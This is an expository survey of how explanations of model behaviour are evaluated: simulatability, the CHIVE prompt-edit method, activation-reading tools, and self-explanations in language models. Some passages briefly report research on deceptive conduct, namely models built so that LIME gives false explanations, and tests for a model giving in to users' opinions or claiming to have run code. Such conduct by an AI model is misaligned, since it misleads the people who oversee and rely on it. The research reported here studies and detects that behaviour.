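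In studies that measured both, people's preferences did not reliably predict their performance. Of the 26 students in the Anchors study, 21 preferred rules and 24 expected to be more precise with them. The other two expected to be more precise with LIME but were more precise with rules. In the study by Luss and Dhurandhar, people who preferred the sequence did particularly well with it, but those who preferred LIME or a single small set did not do particularly well with their favourite.

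Readers' preferences also can't show whether an explanation is false. Slack and colleagues built discriminatory models that caused LIME to produce false explanations. Those explanations could still be short, clear and satisfying, so a reader would have no reason to rate them poorly.

The same problem affects ratings of trust. If two explanations of a model are equally readable but only one is correct, a useful measure of trust should be higher for the correct one. An experiment can test this only if it includes incorrect explanations and the experimenter knows which ones they are.

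### Does memory justify a limit on length?

Researchers often justify a limit on the size of explanations by citing findings about human memory. Koriche and colleagues, for example, cite the figures of seven items and four or five interacting variables. Ramon and colleagues also cite the figure of seven, but they compared only explanations with three and six features, so their results can't show whether people like explanations less when they have more than seven.

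The figure of seven comes from tests in which people see or hear a list, such as a series of digits, and immediately repeat it from memory. Readers of a written explanation don't have to do this, because they can look at it again. Also, if a person remembers something as a unit, the tests count it as one item, so a credit score would be a single item.

The limit on interacting variables applies when someone has to consider several variables together because the effect of each depends on the others. Someone applying a rule with eight conditions joined by "and" doesn't have to do this, because they can check one condition at a time and stop at the first that fails.

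The experiments on prediction don't establish a single limit either. Lage and colleagues found no clear loss of accuracy with up to ten lines of rules, but their participants could search the screen for the line that applied. In the apartment study, eight visible weights seem to have been too many. To calculate a price, a person has to multiply each weight by the matching value and add up the results, which takes eight multiplications, compared with two for the two-feature model.

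A limit of about seven items is therefore easiest to defend when people have to remember an explanation, as when a loan adviser answers customers' questions without looking up the rule. For a written explanation, the right limit depends on its form and on what the reader has to do with it. Designers could find that limit by giving readers explanations of several lengths and measuring their errors and the time they take.

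## Tests on language models: does the explanation predict behaviour?

Language models usually answer in free text rather than choosing a label, and their prompts can run to thousands of words. A set of features often explains such an answer poorly, so researchers tend to use sentences. They judge these explanations by simulatability, which is how well a person or another model can use them to predict new responses.

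### Why a sentence can be shorter than a set of words

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies unexpected behaviour in language models. In one example, a prompt asks Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a short story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses, and its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the show moved from the top of the list to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses. The explanation "it was first on the list" can account for this difference, but a list of words can't, because both prompts contain the same words.

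A sentence can also describe prompts that share no particular word. For example, "The request is in French" covers every request in French, but a set of words that covered them all would have to include most of the French vocabulary.

The output also causes difficulties, because a language model rarely writes exactly the same text twice. If the exact text counted as the decision, almost any explanation would have a precision near zero. Researchers instead ask a yes-or-no question about each response, such as whether the story features *Phineas and Ferb*, and treat the answer as the decision. They can then use an explanation to predict how often the answer is yes over many responses.

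The disadvantage of using sentences as explanations is that it can be unclear which cases they cover. If the explanation is that a model is misled by "names that suggest a range", readers may disagree about whether "start" and "length" are such names.

### Generality and precision

Chen, Zhong and colleagues introduced counterfactual simulatability, a test for explanations of this kind, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). It measures how well an explanation of one answer lets a reader infer the model's answers to related questions.

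*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a model that outputs the explanation that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect the model to answer yes when asked whether starfish swim. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, whether or not starfish actually swim.

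The test only uses questions for which the explanation lets the reader make a confident guess. It has two parts:

- **Precision** is the share of these questions on which the reader's guess matches the model's answer.
- **Generality** is one minus the average similarity between pairs of these questions.

"All aquatic animals swim" is more general than "dolphins swim with their tails" because it applies to questions about many different animals. Generality resembles coverage, but it measures how varied the matching inputs are, not how common they are. Both parts depend on who writes the questions, just as a rule's precision depends on the reference distribution.

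Many studies also collect predictions made without the explanation, as a baseline. An early benchmark of this kind, *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), covered twelve topics related to AI safety and used a language model to make the predictions. It tested four kinds of explanation, including written rationales and Integrated Gradients. On average across the topics, none of them led to better predictions than those made without an explanation.

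### CHIVE: a search by editing prompts

Karvonen and colleagues needed many explanations with known experimental results, so they automated the search for them. Their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Run the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. **Screen.** Have a second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, look for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour, and this question stays fixed from then on.
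3. **Investigate.** Let the second model test possible causes with 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. For each edit, collect new responses and count how many show the behaviour.
4. **Verify.** Have a judge score from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. Only investigations that score at least 8 enter the evaluation data.

An investigation at this standard costs about $1.90 in fees for the second model. Anchors and LIME draw random variants of an input. CHIVE instead tries a few edits that each test a specific idea, so it can find causes that no list of features contains, such as a show's position in a list. But it can't show that it has covered every cause, and it doesn't look for the shortest explanation.

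In one investigation, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum. The function takes two numbers, max and min, multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min. With a max of 10 and a min of 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error.

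| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| none | 87% |
| max and min become a and b | 3% |
| only max changes, to a | 17% |
| only min changes, to offset | 7% |
| max and min become upper and lower | 57% |
| max and min become range and offset | 20% |
| function shown without the surrounding program | 93% |
| comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| request to look for bugs | 43% |

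The explanation is that Gemma relies on the parameter names instead of the arithmetic. It is short and predicts most of the results in the table, including that the error partly returns with the names "upper" and "lower". However, the best-known edit is larger than it needs to be, because renaming either parameter alone removes most of the error.

The written report on this case also rejects the idea that Gemma avoids mentioning bugs in order to be helpful. That conclusion is questionable, because asking for bugs halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong or miss important causes. Their tests therefore treat the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers, rather than the explanations.

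Each investigation supplies up to two true and two false claims of the form "this edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points, and as false if the change was at most 15. Edits with effects in between don't become claims, which would rule out the bug request in the randomNum case, with its effect of 44 points. The gap is useful because two batches of 30 responses to the same prompt can easily differ by 10 points by chance.

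The false claims are hard to dismiss because each was an idea the investigator thought worth testing. For the main tests, Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result they couldn't reproduce. For Gemma, these removals and balancing the numbers of true and false claims left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

### Tools that read a model's activations

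Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that turn a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) into readable text. Activation oracles answer questions about the activations. Natural-language autoencoders describe them in free text. Sparse autoencoders list the learned features that are active, each with a short description.

A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. It was tested both with the conversation alone and with up to five uses of one tool. The score is AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors.

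| What the predictor has | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The results were similar with Qwen3-8B as the model being explained, with more tool calls, and with the unfiltered claims.

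The tools usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For claims where the edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the cause outright only 0.6 per cent of the time. In one case, its descriptions also misled the predictor. Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on Twitch, and although the user had named no channel, it chose "xqc", a default value it had copied from an unrelated tool in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

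These tools have helped researchers find behaviour that they had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such behaviour is easier to detect because it appears as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, and it is difficult to tell which part matters. The experiment doesn't cover methods that alter activations, because altering them would come close to running the test whose result the predictor is supposed to predict.

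### Models' explanations of their own answers

The easiest way to get an explanation is to ask the model for one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested such explanations on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered the questions and explained their answers, either by reasoning before the answer or by justifying it afterwards. A judge then predicted the model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the explanation and then with it.

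Explanations raised a weaker language-model judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average, and a stronger judge's by about 15. Reasoning given before the answer helped no more than a justification given after it.

Twenty-eight people took a similar test with GPT-4's explanations. The explanations made them much more confident in their predictions, raising their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 14 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance.

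The language-model judges may have gained more than the people because they could decline to predict, whereas the people had to guess every time. On one type of follow-up question, the weaker judge's accuracy without an explanation was 40.5 per cent. That is worse than tossing a coin, so refusals probably counted as errors. If so, part of the gain came from answering more often.

People's accuracy depended more on how the follow-up questions were made than on the explanations. Language models wrote some of the questions freely, and Hong and Roth made the others by changing the original question in a specific way. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

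| Follow-up questions | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| written by GPT-3.5 | 56 | 54 |
| written by GPT-4 | 46 | 47 |
| written by Llama 3.3 | 58 | 58 |
| an assumption reversed | 36 | 40 |
| a relevant fact added | 76 | 82 |
| a key term replaced | 76 | 80 |
| "some", "most" or "all" exchanged | 82 | 84 |

Accuracy differs by up to 46 points between types of question, but explanations change it by at most six. If a follow-up is close to the original question, people can do well by assuming that the model will repeat its answer. If the follow-up changes a condition that the explanation doesn't mention, the explanation doesn't help them predict the answer. A researcher who used only questions written by GPT-3.5 would conclude that explanations slightly reduce accuracy, while one who only added facts to the original question would conclude that they improve it.

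### Quoted evidence and written reasoning

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own explanations with sentences built from feature attributions. The models answered questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. An attribution method changed parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that most affected each answer. Hong and Roth put that sentence and word into a fixed template, such as "the model mainly relies on the following sentences". The judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the model's answer to another question about the same passage.

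The table shows the average length of the explanations for Llama 3 (8B) and the resulting change in the share of answers predicted exactly, over 1,204 pairs of questions.

| Explanation | Words | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| most important word | 10.0 | −0.3 |
| most important sentence | 36.4 | +16.9 |
| that sentence and a word | 45.4 | +8.9 |
| same evidence, reworded by GPT-4o mini | 30.5 | +1.7 |
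| model's justification after the answer | 26.0 | +3.2 |
| model's reasoning before the answer | 31.3 | +24.0 |

The shortest explanation didn't help, but length doesn't explain the other differences. The model's reasoning was about as long as the reworded evidence and helped far more. Adding one word to the quoted sentence halved its benefit, although the judge still had the whole sentence. This suggests that both wording and content affected the judge. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the quoted sentence helped by only 3.9 points, and adding the word made no difference. The model's reasoning still helped by 17.9 points, so its benefit is the more dependable finding.

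It is less clear that the reasoning gave the judge any information about the model. The judge's prompt contained both questions and the model's first answer, but not the passage, so an explanation that quotes or describes the passage gives the judge facts that only the model had. In the main example of reasoning that helped, the reasoning included a statement that the passage doesn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the follow-up question was about when this office was founded.

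Hong and Roth made two further comparisons that help to separate facts about the passage from facts about the model. A randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the most important one, so choosing the right sentence matters. They also gave the judge Llama's reasoning and asked it to predict the answers of two other models. Accuracy still rose by an average of 18.2 points, about three quarters of the 24.0-point gain for Llama's own answers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from information that would help anyone answer questions about the passage.

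### Explanations of longer texts

Summaries and advice are harder to predict than short answers, because a reader can't foresee the exact words. Limpijankit and colleagues break each explanation into small units, such as "the summary should include the key event". They check whether each unit applies to a new input and whether the model's new output contains it. Precision is the share of units that the output contains.

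People rated GPT-4 Turbo's explanations for two tasks, news summaries and medical advice. For summaries, precision was 0.81 when the model reasoned before answering and 0.89 when it justified its answer afterwards. For medical advice, the figures were 0.51 and 0.59. The medical explanations were also less general, scoring 0.20 and 0.26 compared with about 0.5 for summaries, because they depended on particular symptoms.

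Limpijankit and colleagues conclude that the test may work better for tasks that need skill than for tasks that need knowledge. The difference may also be partly due to guessing, because almost any competent summary includes the key event. A reader could predict this without an explanation, and the precision scores don't subtract such guesses. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations into units correctly for 96 per cent of the summaries but only 57 per cent of the medical advice, so faulty units may account for some of the low medical scores. When the model could see the original explanation while writing the new output, precision rose to 1.00, which shows that an output that follows its explanation can score highly.

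### Does the judge use the explanation?

A strong judge can often predict a model's behaviour without an explanation, so it may learn nothing new from a correct one. Opus 4.8 reached an AUROC of 0.814 from the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues also described four strange behaviours to two older versions of Opus. Other researchers had found their causes with a natural-language autoencoder. For every behaviour, both versions named the cause among their first three guesses in at least 60 per cent of attempts.

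Comparing predictions with and without the explanation controls for what the judge already knew. But a strong judge has less room to improve, which may be why the stronger judge in the StrategyQA experiment gained half as much as the weaker one. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this problem in data from a model that reasons before answering. They kept only claims to which the predictor had given a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 without a tool. The predictor's AUROC on these claims was 0.78, so it had room to improve, but the tools still didn't help.

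Explanations do influence strong judges. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to write explanations like those from CHIVE, then gave these explanations to five judges of different strengths. Explanations the models wrote before this training had made no difference to any judge. After training, the explanations helped weak judges predict better but made strong judges predict worse, because they were confident, specific and often wrong. A strong judge that relied only on its own knowledge would not have been misled.

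This conflicts with a 2026 study by Mayne and colleagues, in which models' own explanations helped predict their behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks may account for the difference, since the models in that study explained classifications of tabular data instead of odd behaviour in conversations.

### Small edits written by the model itself

A model can also explain a decision by writing the smallest counterfactual edit to the input that it predicts would reverse the decision. Researchers can test this explanation without judging its wording, by running the model on the edited input and checking whether the decision changes. They can also measure the size of the edit.

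Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, found that models struggle to write an edit that reverses their decision while changing as little as possible. They used tabular data, for which a program can find the smallest edit that works by trying the alternatives. When models were asked only to reverse the decision, they usually succeeded but changed far more than necessary. When they were also asked to make the edit as small as possible, they usually changed too little to reverse the decision.

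Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The table gives results for six of the models with the simplest prompt. Closeness is 1 minus the ratio of the edit distance to the length of the longer text, so an unchanged text scores 1.

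| Model | Reviews: decision reversed | Reviews: closeness | Sentence pairs: decision reversed | Sentence pairs: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1B | 3.0% | 0.50 | 22.4% | 0.75 |
| Llama, 8B | 79.9% | 0.70 | 64.8% | 0.76 |
| Llama, 70B | 82.4% | 0.88 | 87.2% | 0.78 |
| Qwen, 1.5B | 16.6% | 0.61 | 52.8% | 0.76 |
| Qwen, 7B | 64.8% | 0.73 | 80.0% | 0.79 |
| Qwen, 72B | 94.0% | 0.78 | 93.7% | 0.77 |

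Larger models were much better at reversing their own decisions. Across all settings, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also concentrated their edits more on words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

Closeness doesn't measure how far an edit is from the smallest one that would work, and Kalyvas and colleagues don't claim it does. The average also includes failed edits. With a different prompt, the smallest Llama model scored 0.83 for closeness on reviews but reversed only 3.5 per cent of its decisions. In an example from the prompts, the model changes a review's description of a film from dull, predictable and unengaging to engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Changing one or two of these words might have been enough. A program could test this by undoing each change in turn and checking whether the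 decision stays reversed.

The second prompt asked the model to list the words responsible for its decision and then edit only those. Kalyvas and colleagues report that this made edits smaller but less effective, though on average it reversed 63 per cent of decisions, compared with 62 per cent for the simplest prompt and 65 per cent for one that kept the original decision in the conversation. The larger Qwen models did reverse fewer decisions with it. On reviews, for example, closeness for Qwen 32B rose from 0.74 to 0.90, while the share of reversed decisions fell from 92 to 82 per cent. The largest Llama model improved on both measures, so smaller edits are not always less effective.

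The two studies may differ because a model's decision about a film review is easy to reverse. A good writer can make a review more favourable by replacing "dull" with "gripping", without knowing anything about the particular model. Reversing a decision about tabular data may require knowing that the model's income threshold is 48,000 and not 52,000. Kalyvas and colleagues could test this possibility by having one model write the edits for another. If those edits worked as well as the ones models write for themselves, the success of large models would reflect their skill at the task more than knowledge of themselves.

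### Training models to predict their own behaviour

Training can improve models' predictions of their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims from CHIVE and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After one of its own responses, each model had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change its behaviour. The claims about the smaller model came from investigations by Opus, while the larger model had investigated itself.

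Both models improved substantially on claims from new investigations, including conversations from an automated safety-testing program that was not used in training. Their AUROC came within 0.03 of that of Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations.

The training also helped with planted hints, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model was asked whether its answer would change without the hint. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time. After training, when the hint was a user's opinion about a moral dispute, it correctly answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases in which the hint had mattered and wrongly did so in 9 per cent of the others. The larger model learned to rank such cases better but still usually answered no, and it answered yes in only 11 per cent of the cases in which the user's opinion had mattered.

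A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has access to its internal state, or because it has learned how it tends to behave. To tell these apart, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 (8B) on identical claims about one of them, and then on identical claims about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it, so there was no sign that internal access helped.

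*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate role, the observer, which answers questions about what the model does as an assistant. Because both roles use the same network, the observer can draw on the computation behind the assistant's responses.

In the first stage of training, the observer learned to predict facts about the assistant's responses and to identify traits that a hidden instruction had given the assistant. The second stage used claims made with the CHIVE method and multiple-choice questions. For each CHIVE question, the observer predicted the probability of a behaviour after an edit, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the measured rate.

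On five tests for misbehaviour, such as giving in to a user's opinion or claiming to have run code, the observer had an average AUROC of 0.907 when it answered immediately. A more capable outside model that read the conversation reached 0.828, and asking the assistant directly gave 0.776. The second stage, meant to improve answers that follow written reasoning, raised their AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823. That gain can't be credited to the CHIVE questions alone, and the observer still did better when it answered immediately.

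To test whether the shared network mattered, the researchers trained two larger models from other families on the same data. These scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which the researchers take as evidence that internal access helps. However, the outside model without this training scored 0.828, so the training may have suited the two larger models badly. Karvonen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using two models of similar size and testing each in both roles, but they tested how well the models predicted the effects of edits, not how well they detected misbehaviour.
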